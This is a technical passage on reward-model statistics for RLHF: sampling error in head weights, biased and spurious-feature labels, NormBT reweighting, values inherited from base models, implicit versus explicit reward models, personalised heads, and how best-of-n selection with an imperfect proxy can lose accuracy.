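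The standard errors from large-sample theory are more informative in a small case. Let two features have uncorrelated differences with variances 1 and 0.01, let w* = (0.2, 0.2), and collect 10,000 comparisons. Margins are small, so the logistic slope is close to 1/4 throughout and the standard error of a weight is approximately 1/√(n × ¼ × variance):

- for the first weight, 1/√(10,000 × 0.25 × 1) = 0.02
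- for the second weight, 1/√(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.01) = 0.2

The first weight is ten standard errors from zero, but the second is one standard error from zero, so there is roughly a 16% chance that the learned head gets the second weight's sign wrong.

As before, a wrong weight on a feature is hard to detect with a test set in which that feature hardly varies. A fitted head of (0.2, 0), whose second weight is off by one standard error, reverses only 3.2% of the true rankings on pairs with the training variances, but 25% on pairs of completions where both features vary equally.

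Bringing the second standard error down to 0.02 would take a million comparisons of the same kind, but only 10,000 if the second feature varied as much as the first. Zhu and colleagues suggest, more generally, choosing the pairs for which Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹Δ is largest. In the example, this measure is about 100 for a unit difference in the second feature and about 1 for a unit difference in the first.

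### When the best-fitting head picks the wrong answer

Weak coverage becomes harmful once a system acts on the scores. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers to one prompt, three features and w* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, one is between a₂ and a₃, and none includes a₄.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
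|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The difference between a₁ and a₂ is (0, 1, 0), so the many comparisons between them determine the second weight accurately. Only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ involves the first weight. The worse answer, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If it does, the fit makes the first weight as large as the limits on the head allow. (Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and the head's length to be at most 2. The last column applies these limits for large n.) A system that returns the highest-scoring answer then returns a₁, whose true reward is one unit lower than that of a₄.

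This problem remains for every n, because the design never includes a second comparison on the first weight. The expected loss is at least 0.1 by the theorem, and it is about 0.27 for large n.

A pessimistic estimate gives each answer the lowest score it gets from any head in the confidence region. After one comparison, first weights as low as the true −1 are still plausible, so the pessimistic scores of a₁ and a₂ are no higher than −0.9 and −1.0. The score of a₃ is exactly 0 because its features are all zero. The pessimistic score of a₄ depends only on the well-measured second weight and approaches 0.1 as comparisons accumulate. The pessimistic rule therefore picks a₃ while data are scarce and a₄ after that, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n. In general, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for this rule requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best answers, but not those of the bad ones.

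The construction is artificial, since real datasets rarely contain so little information about one direction, but it isolates the mechanism well. Choosing the answer with the highest predicted reward favours answers whose reward is overestimated, and the largest errors occur where there are the fewest comparisons.

Pessimism is one of several ways to act on a set of plausible heads. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those consistent with the feedback and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose comparisons fix the first weight at 1 but leave the second anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Completion P has features (2, 0), so it scores 2.0 whatever the second weight is, while Q has features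 (2.5, 3) and scores between 1.0 and 4.0. A pessimistic rule returns P because its lowest score is higher. But returning P could forgo as much as 2.0 units of reward, while returning Q could forgo at most 1.0. Lazzati and Metelli measure loss this way for planning, and by that measure Q is the robust choice.

Lazzati and Metelli call the size of that worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too large, no choice of head will help, and the developer must get other comparisons or accept a weaker guarantee.

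### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

So far we have assumed that the labelers choose according to w*. If they don't, more data brings the head closer to a target other than w*.

An appendix by Zhu and colleagues shows that, with unlimited data, the loss is the sum of a term that depends only on how unpredictable the labelers are and the KL divergence between the labelers' choice probabilities and the head's. Training can reduce only the divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It therefore recovers w* when the labelers follow w*, and in general it finds the head that best matches their choice probabilities.

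In the earlier example with accuracy and length features, suppose the two feature differences are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The designer wants w* = (1, 0), but the labelers favour longer answers and choose according to (1, 0.5). With 100 comparisons, the fitted length weight is about 0.5 with a standard error of roughly 0.24, so a careful analyst might still consider the correct value, zero, plausible. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.024, which puts zero more than 20 standard errors away and makes the wrong head look certain.

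Pessimism doesn't help here, because it guards only against heads in the confidence region, which has shrunk around (1, 0.5) and no longer contains w*. Held-out comparisons from the same labelers don't reveal the error either, because the wrong head predicts them better than the true head does. The developer would need a different source of judgement, such as expert labels, correctness checks or instructions that change how the labelers choose.

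A head can also overvalue length even when the labelers do not. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, point out that the same human feedback can be interpreted in different ways, and that reward models can come to rely on spurious features such as length. Suppose the labelers follow w* exactly, but the differences in accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.95 because better answers in the dataset also tend to be longer. The variance of Δ is then 1.95 along the direction in which both rise together, but only 0.05 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The second direction distinguishes a preference for accuracy from a preference for length, and when margins are small, the standard error is about six times larger along it than along the first.

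When a positive weight on length comes from sampling error, it shrinks with more data, and fastest with pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate. If the labelers like long answers, however, their labels on those same pairs would only confirm the bias. The weight alone is therefore not enough to decide what data to collect next.

### Pairs that lie far apart produce larger updates

The update for one comparison also depends on how far apart the two completions are in feature space. Its length is η(1 − σ(w · Δ))‖Δ‖, so if two pairs have the same margin w · Δ, the pair with the longer Δ moves the head further. The update also changes the pair's own margin, by an amount proportional to ‖Δ‖². If two pairs start with the same margin but one differs by 10 units and the other by 1, a step on the first changes its margin a hundred times as much as a step on the second.

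Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined this effect in full reward models, whose backbones train along with the head. The formula is exact for the head, but for the backbone they derived only an upper bound, which assumes that completions with similar features also respond similarly to changes in the backbone's parameters. They therefore measured the gradient and found that, among comparisons with nearly equal prediction error, its size rose systematically with the distance between the two feature vectors.

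On RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs in four categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between the two responses and the smallest gradients. This makes sense because a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug are nearly the same text, while a refusal and a harmful answer have almost no text in common.

Under this section's opening assumptions, the larger updates from pairs that differ more do not introduce statistical bias. Such pairs carry more information about the head, and the standard loss weights them accordingly. Any reweighting that depends only on Δ keeps the same target, w*, but somewhat increases sampling error when data are plentiful. The dependence on distance can do harm when those assumptions fail, for instance because training stops early or because a tiny difference in features corresponds to a decisive difference in quality. The score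 gap cannot exceed ‖w‖ · ‖Δ‖, so ranking a pair with such a tiny difference confidently requires a large weight along a direction where most pairs barely vary.

Xie and colleagues propose a correction, NormBT, that multiplies each comparison's loss by μ/‖Δ‖, where μ is a running average of the feature distance ‖Δ‖ over recent batches. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss by moving features apart. Two pairs with equal prediction error then produce updates of equal length at the head. They tested NormBT on two backbones, gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each with two sets of 80,000 comparisons, and tuned the learning rate separately for the standard loss. They scored each model by the percentage of RewardBench pairs it ranked correctly.

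| Backbone and comparisons | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 75.24 | 76.96 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

(The average of 75.24 for Llama on Unified-Feedback appears to be a slip. The four category scores behind it average 74.70, which would make that gain 2.3 points instead of 1.7.)

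The reasoning gains average 5.3 points. Xie and colleagues compared the RewardBench pairs that only one of two models ranked correctly and found that NormBT's advantage was largest at small distances, as the explanation predicts. On harder benchmarks, the gains were 4.1 points on RewardBench-2, 1.1 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations.

Two simpler remedies did much less than NormBT. Clipping large gradients raised the Gemma model's average on Unified-Feedback from 72.25 to 72.69. Hong and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to the growing spread of feature-vector lengths during training, and they add a penalty that keeps the sum of rewards in each batch near zero. In Xie and colleagues' test, this penalty left the average at 72.23 and the reasoning score at 74.40. Neither remedy changes the relative weight of pairs in the way NormBT does.

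Reweighting can lower accuracy on pairs that lie far apart. With Llama on the Skywork comparisons, NormBT lowered accuracy on chat from 86.03 to 83.80 and on safety from 89.86 to 88.78. Pairs in both categories tend to be much further apart than reasoning pairs.

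## What the shared features can and cannot express

The previous sections assumed that some head w* on the backbone's features gives the true reward exactly. A real backbone may have no such head, because the true reward can depend on something the features don't record, such as whether a cited court case exists, or on a combination of features that no weighted sum reproduces.

### The part of the true reward outside the features

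For a pair of completions, let g be the true reward gap. Over any fixed distribution of pairs, we can split it as

g = w° · Δ + e,

where w° is the head that makes the average of e² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives w° = Σ_D⁻¹ × (average of gΔ), provided Σ_D is invertible, and the remainder e is then uncorrelated with every feature difference. Both factors depend on which pairs people compare. When the true reward is linear, that dependence cancels and w° equals w* for every distribution. When there is a remainder, the best head for one set of pairs can be a bad head for another.

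Suppose the backbone records length but not accuracy, and the designer wants accuracy and slightly dislikes length. Let A and L be the differences in accuracy and length between two answers, each with variance 1, and let g = A − 0.2L. If better answers in the training data tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.6 between A and L, the best weight on length is

average of gL = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

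The head rewards length, which the designer dislikes, because length is the only feature that gives information about accuracy. This works better on the training pairs than the designer's own weight of −0.2. With Gaussian differences, the head's weight of 0.4 misranks 35% of the pairs, while the designer's would misrank 65%. The head's weight becomes unreliable when the correlation between length and accuracy changes.

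| Correlation of accuracy and length | Best weight on length | Pairs misranked by the trained head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (training) | 0.4 | 35% |
| 0 | −0.2 | 56% |
| −0.6 | −0.8 | 75% |

In the earlier examples, the weight on length was wrong because there were too few informative comparisons or because labelers liked long answers. Here the labelers follow the true reward, length varies widely, and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. (A Bradley-Terry fit would give about 0.36 instead of 0.4, because the missing quality acts as noise in the labels, but the sign is the same.) As with biased labelers, the problem can't be detected by testing on held-out comparisons from the same source.

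The correlation can also change because of how a system uses the score. Suppose a writer divides a fixed effort of 1 between polish p and accuracy a, the true reward is √p + √a, and the score measures only polish. The true reward peaks at 1.41 with an even split. The score peaks when all the effort goes into polish, and the true reward is then 1.0. This happens because effort spent on polish is unavailable for accuracy, and the score keeps rising with polish. If the same effort improved both, maximising polish would not reduce accuracy.

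A linear head can misrank replies even when the backbone's features record every relevant quality. For example, a refusal is the better reply only when the request is harmful. Suppose one feature marks refusals and another marks harmful prompts. The prompt feature cancels from every comparison because both replies answer the same prompt, so the head must give refusals a single weight for all prompts. If 70% of the relevant comparisons involve harmful prompts, that weight is positive, and the head also ranks the refusal first on every harmless prompt. The head can rank both kinds correctly only if the backbone already computes a feature that combines the two, such as one that is high only when a refusal answers a harmful request. ArmoRM avoids this restriction by letting the weights depend on the prompt.

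### Skills and values that come from the base model

One way to investigate how much a real backbone leaves out is to change the backbone and keep the comparisons the same. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several open language models on the same mixture of two preference datasets. On their benchmark, a reward model must score one correct completion above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%.

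| Base model | Average | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored ten points higher on math than its Llama counterpart and slightly higher than one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 69.9. Malik and colleagues connect this with the Qwen models' strength in mathematics. The math set has only 183 prompts, so the ten-point gap is about two standard errors, and the results for each model come from the best of several training settings. Still, large differences between base models remained even though training updated the whole network and could therefore have improved the features.

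Reward models can also inherit values from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 phrasings, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They then looked up the ranks of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, friends, family).

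For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized (a standardised difference of 0.40 to 0.43) and visible even in the ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, these included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

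These ten models differ in more than their base, so Christian and colleagues also examined the language models directly. They compared the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

A result from the theory of RLHF turns such differences in log probability into a reward. For the objective with a KL penalty given earlier, the best possible policy is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives

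r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x).

Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues computed this reward for the step from Gemma to Llama. They weighted each token by its average probability under the two models, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever output dominate the ranking. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first, and only a formatting mark ranked below "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

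Their own training runs are the cleanest evidence, because both base models received the same comparisons and training settings. With 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 steps, then stopped narrowing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the gap shrank with more data, but mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons. In an exploratory extension with Qwen, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap to either Llama or Gemma. A Llama and a Gemma reward model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, but that group's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values as well.

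Christian and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. A newly added head starts with random weights, so a consistent leaning has to come from the backbone. One plausible explanation is that preference datasets consist mostly of full-length answers, which determine the head along the directions in which full-length answers differ. Where "Love" and "Freedom" fall along those directions depends on the backbone, and few comparisons in the data correct it. If this is right, the gap is larger on one-word answers than on ordinary ones. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which is still short.

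The gap means that a developer who chooses the preference data carefully, but chooses the base model for its benchmark scores, unintentionally chooses some of the reward model's values too. The gap isn't in itself an error by either model, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the correct answer.

Reward models also favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues collected completions to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different bases rank the eight completions for each prompt. Because the completions differ in quality, the relevant comparison is how different reward models rank the same language model's text. Reward models built on Tulu (an Allen Institute for AI series built on Llama) ranked Tulu's completions higher than the others did, and the same held for Llama and Qwen. The preference was small but statistically significant, and it persisted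 when the team separated the reward models by training data. Training on Tulu's preference data, which includes Tulu completions, had a separate effect and raised the ranking of Tulu's text further.

The test can't show whether the lean comes from style or from shared judgement, because a base model whose features mark a certain way of explaining things as good will also tend to write that way. In either case, reward models built on the same base will tend to share the lean, so averaging their scores would not remove it.

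### A head on hidden states and a reward from token probabilities

The formula for r suggests a way to do without the head, which is to train a language model π on preference comparisons with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the score, where π_ref is the model before training. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an implicit reward model, and one with a head an explicit reward model. Both can start from the same language model and use the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry loss, but earlier studies had found that implicit reward models often rank new completions less accurately.

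The reason is easiest to see with one-token answers and a frozen backbone. The unembedding layer holds one vector U_y for each token y, and the log probability of y after prompt x is U_y · h minus a normalising term, where h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The normalising term is the same for both answers and cancels, so the reward gap between y₁ and y₂ is

β(U_y₁ − U_y₂) · h, minus its value before training.

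Suppose an implicit reward model is trained to score "yes" above "no". Each step changes only the vectors for those two words, so the reward gap between "sure" and "nope" stays at zero however long training lasts. An explicit model uses a single head for all answers. Each step adds a multiple of φ(x, yes) − φ(x, no) to that head, which raises the reward for "sure" above that for "nope" whenever the backbone represents the difference between "sure" and "nope" in a similar direction to the difference between "yes" and "no".

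Razin and colleagues compare the implicit and explicit models for one-token answers and frozen hidden states, assuming both models can fit the training data. They prove that on pairs of answers that never occurred in training, the implicit model has an accuracy of exactly one half, counting ties as half correct. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair that the maximum-margin head ranks correctly. Both models are linear, but in the implicit one, different tokens share no features.

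Longer answers usually share some tokens, and the implicit reward model can then do worse than random guessing. If two words are both likely in the same position, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. A training step that raises the reward of one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases of the replies. Across four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, both kinds scored 100% on the original replies. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. These runs trained all parameters, so the effect does not depend on freezing the backbone.

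They then trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback (general chat) or RewardMATH (mathematics). They tested the chat models on new wording, using paraphrases and translations of the test answers, and on a new domain, using mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, the new wording came from a different set of math problems and answers, and the new domain was chat and code.

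| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results on new wording fit the theory. The implicit models' ten-point advantage when they move from chat to mathematics and code does not follow from the theory, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open. The explicit models, which use a head on hidden states, are thus better at recognising the same content in other words, but they don't generalise better in every respect. Their features also depend partly on wording, since these models lost almost nine points when the chat answers were paraphrased or translated.

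Razin and colleagues showed on one task that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but it could not generate any correct routes. So, at least for this task, the difficulty of writing good answers does not explain the gap between implicit and explicit models. The researchers also ruled out the use of intermediate tokens and the subtraction of the reference model's log probability as causes of the gap.

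### One set of features, many people

People want different things from an answer, which gives another test of what shared features can express. If a backbone's features capture the qualities that people disagree about, it should be possible to describe each person's preferences with a different head on the same features.

Suppose two groups of raters judge answers that differ in accuracy and length, with uncorrelated differences of variance 1. Both groups value accuracy, but group A likes long answers and group B likes short ones, so w_A = (1, 2) and w_B = (1, −2). A single head fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from both groups is about (0.6, 0), because the length preferences cancel. Even with no labelling mistakes, this pooled head misranks 35% of pairs for each group.

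If both groups judge the same kinds of pairs and the margins are small, the pooled head is close to an average of w_A and w_B, so it can't reverse a pair that both groups rank the same way. It can reverse such a pair if the groups judge different kinds of pairs. For example, suppose two other features are detail and warmth, with w_A = (−1, 3) and w_B = (3, −1), and group A's comparisons differ only in detail while group B's differ only in warmth. The pooled head learns the detail weight from A and the warmth weight from B, which gives (−1, −1). If one answer has one more unit of both qualities than another, each group prefers it by a margin of 2, but the pooled head scores it 2 lower. Separate heads would avoid this reversal, but each would lack a weight for the quality its group never compared.

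In the example with accuracy and length, the correct heads for A and B rank 70% of pairs in opposite orders, even though each describes its own group perfectly. The vector w_A − w_B measures a difference in taste, so more data will not and should not shrink it.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler case, in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that always returns the majority's choice dissatisfies 49% of people every time, and one that picks in proportion to the votes dissatisfies everyone about half the time. A system that could match its answer to the person asking could satisfy everyone.

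One proposal is to record which rater made each comparison, then use many raters' comparisons to learn one set of reward features and a weight vector for each rater. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, which is a small logistic regression. In experiments with language models, the advantage of this method over a single reward for everyone grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed.

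Barreto and colleagues also derive how the number of raters limits what such data can show. For m raters with n comparisons each, a fixed model's average loss on the data differs from its average loss on the whole population by at most

(1/3m) · [ q + √(q² + 18qm(V₁/n + V₂)) ], with q = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, V₁ is its average variance among one rater's comparisons, and V₂ is the variance of the average loss from rater to rater. More comparisons per rater shrink only the V₁ term. Take V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 comparisons. With 100 raters who make 100 comparisons each, the bound is 0.043. With 10,000 raters who make one each, it is 0.006. For learning about a population, then, more raters are better than more comparisons per rater. The bound doesn't address how to learn one person's weights, and a single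 comparison reveals very little about those.

### How much personal heads gain on real data

The evidence that personal heads help with real raters is weak. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied two methods that compute a person's reward on a frozen backbone as φ(x, y) · V w_u, where the K columns of the matrix V are heads shared by everyone and w_u contains person u's K weights. With K = 8 and 4,096 features, each new person requires estimating 8 weights instead of 4,096.

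LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling; Bose et al., 2025) requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The new method, reward basis decomposition, allows weights of any sign and splits them into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. Allowing negative weights matters when people have opposite tastes. In a test with 60 simulated users and one shared column, reward basis decomposition predicted 89% of held-out choices. LoRe predicted 51%, because with one column everyone's weight must equal one, so everyone gets the same reward head.

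Eldagla and colleagues used the features of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to predict the choices of 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The original Skywork head predicted 64.0% of held-out choices correctly. The new method reached about 67% at every K from 1 to 20, while LoRe reached about 61% for K of 5 or more. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, a clear sign of overfitting.

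The whole gain came from the common part, since removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations also did not help when Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty on them, removed it, or looked separately at the people with the most comparisons. They also fitted the method to 140 people and adapted it to 60 new ones.

| Comparisons from the new person | Common head only | With personal weights |
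|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The common head was almost three points better than the Skywork head for people whose choices weren't in its training data. Personal weights didn't improve on the common head at any number of comparisons.

LoRe's published accuracies are higher, but a bug in its released code inflated them. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the backbone received the rejected answers with brackets and quotation marks around them. A head could distinguish the two by punctuation alone. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed the cause in private correspondence.

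The angle between two heads can be a poor guide to how similar their scores are, as the common head shows. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a common head to each, the two heads had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices about equally well. A common head also may not transfer to another dataset. One fitted to PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, predicted 59.8% of Community Alignment choices, worse than the original Skywork head. The two datasets differ in both prompts and people, so either difference could explain the result.

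Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find backbone features on which people differ, provided the preferences were strong. They took real response pairs from PRISM and planted an artificial preference in the features, with one group of users for it and another against it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have detected strong, opposed preferences along one direction, but they acknowledge that it could still miss weaker ones.

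A rough calculation shows how easily that can happen. Suppose eight shared directions have uncorrelated differences with variance 1, the common head has length 1, and one person's head differs from it by 0.28 in a perpendicular direction. The two heads then rank 9% of pairs in opposite orders. Most of these pairs are near-ties, where the person's own choice is nearly random, so even a perfectly known personal head would predict only about 0.7 percentage points more of that person's choices than the common head. The personal head also has to be estimated from limited data. The median person in Community Alignment provides about 135 training comparisons after Eldagla and colleagues set aside two fifths for validation and testing. With that many, the standard error of each weight is about 0.17, and the typical error over all eight weights has length 0.49, well above the 0.28 difference between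 the heads. Without a penalty that shrinks the weights, a new person would have to make about 400 comparisons before the typical error was as small as that difference.

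## Choosing the best of many completions with an imperfect head

Best-of-n uses only the completion that the learned head ranks highest, and a larger n makes that completion more unusual. For Gaussian features, we can calculate its average quality exactly.

### The expected gain for Gaussian features

We again assume that the completions to a prompt are independent and have Gaussian features with covariance Σ. We measure both rewards relative to their averages over completions to this prompt, so each has mean zero. The true reward V = w* · φ has standard deviation s* = √(w*ᵀΣw*), and the proxy reward U = ŵ · φ has standard deviation ŝ = √(ŵᵀΣŵ). The correlation between U and V is the head correlation ρ.

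When two variables are jointly Gaussian, the average of one given the other lies on a straight line:

E[V | U = u] = ρ(s*/ŝ)u.

The choice of the winner depends only on the proxy rewards, and the completions are independent, so the winner's expected true reward given its proxy reward lies on the same line.

Now let mₙ be the expected value of the largest of n independent standard normal variables. The winner's proxy reward averages ŝmₙ. Putting this into the line cancels ŝ and gives

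expected true reward of the proxy's choice = ρ · s* · mₙ.

Selecting with the true head would give a gain of s*mₙ, so selecting with the proxy achieves a fraction ρ of the best possible gain for any n. The factor mₙ never exceeds √(2 ln n) and approaches this bound slowly. At n = 16, mₙ is 1.77 and the bound is 2.35.

Yu and colleagues prove a version of this result in an appendix. They fix one prompt and assume that both rewards are linear in centred Gaussian features. They also assume that the two heads agree on a feature subspace containing w*, so all of the learned head's error lies outside that subspace. Their factor is 1/√(1 + e²/s*²), where e² is the variance that the error adds to the score. This factor equals ρ if the features inside the subspace are uncorrelated with those outside it, an assumption they use in the proof but do not state. The derivation above requires only that the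 two scores are jointly Gaussian.

In the running example with w* = (1, 0), ŵ = (1, 0.5) and variances (1, 16), accuracy contributes a variance of 1 to the proxy score and length contributes 4. So s* = 1 and ŝ = √5 ≈ 2.24, and ρ is 0.447 as before.

| n | True reward, selecting with the true head | True reward, selecting with the proxy | Proxy reward of the proxy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 2.30 |
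| 16 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 3.95 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 5.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 7.25 |

At n = 16, the chosen answer is on average 0.79 units more accurate than an ordinary one and 6.3 units longer. Length accounts for four fifths of the chosen answer's proxy reward, the same as its share of the proxy's variance. In about one case in five, the chosen answer is less accurate than an ordinary one. The proxy needs nearly 60 completions to match the gain that the true head gets from four.

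In this model, as long as ρ is positive, the true reward never falls as the number of completions, n, grows, although the proxy reward increasingly overstates the gain. If ρ is negative, as it was when accuracy and length had a correlation of −0.9, the true reward falls from the second completion onwards. No value of ρ makes the true reward rise first and fall later.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

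Real reward models do produce a rise followed by a fall. Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a public OpenAssistant reward model to choose among them. They tested this on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder math problems (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
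|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Two Skywork reward models also lost accuracy on GSM8K at large n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same rise and fall on GSM8K with several language models. Their evidence is only partly independent, because they used the same OpenAssistant reward model and the two papers share an author.

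A fall from the peak and a fall below the starting point have different explanations, so accuracy at n = 1 matters too. The tables in Yu and colleagues' paper don't list it, but they give an approximate upper limit. Every selection rule returns the same answer when there is only one completion, so the starting accuracy can't be much higher than the lowest peak that any rule reached, which is about 77.0% on GSM8K and 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the final accuracy of 71.5% could therefore be up to about five points below the start or somewhat above it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the final accuracy was 1.7%. It would be surprising if the language model started below that, since their penalty method got 22.9% of its answers right, so the proxy very probably ended up worse than picking an answer at random.

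Treating correctness as either 0 or 1 doesn't let the Gaussian model explain these falls. Suppose an answer is correct when its hidden quality exceeds a threshold, and this quality and the proxy reward are jointly Gaussian with positive correlation. A higher proxy reward then always means a higher chance of being correct, so accuracy rises with n.

Accuracy averaged over prompts can rise and then fall as n grows, even if it doesn't do so on any single prompt. Suppose that on 80% of prompts, half the completions are correct and always outscore the wrong ones. On the other 20%, nine completions in ten are correct, but the wrong ones always score higher. Overall accuracy when choosing the best of n completions is then 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ. It starts at 58%, reaches 88% at n = 8 and falls back to 80% for large n, because accuracy on the first group soon levels off near 100% while accuracy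 on the second keeps falling toward zero. A curve averaged over a benchmark therefore can't show whether the proxy fails in the far tail on every prompt or ranks wrong completions above correct ones on some prompts.

In one example from Yu and colleagues, a question about three people's laundry, the proxy reward ranks a wrong answer near the top of 1,000. The answer has numbered steps and equations, but it halves the wrong person's 100 pounds, getting 50 instead of 200, and omits the required final line with the answer. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some ignore the required format, so part of the measured loss may come from formatting instead of reasoning.

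### Errors that cancel or reverse the gain

To find out what the Gaussian model leaves out, we write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the proxy's error. In the running example, X is half the length, which is Gaussian and independent of accuracy. We can change the shape of the error's distribution or how the error relates to the true reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how distribution shape affects the average of V among completions with U above a threshold, as the threshold rises. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Best-of-n with a large n has much the same effect as a high threshold. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows.

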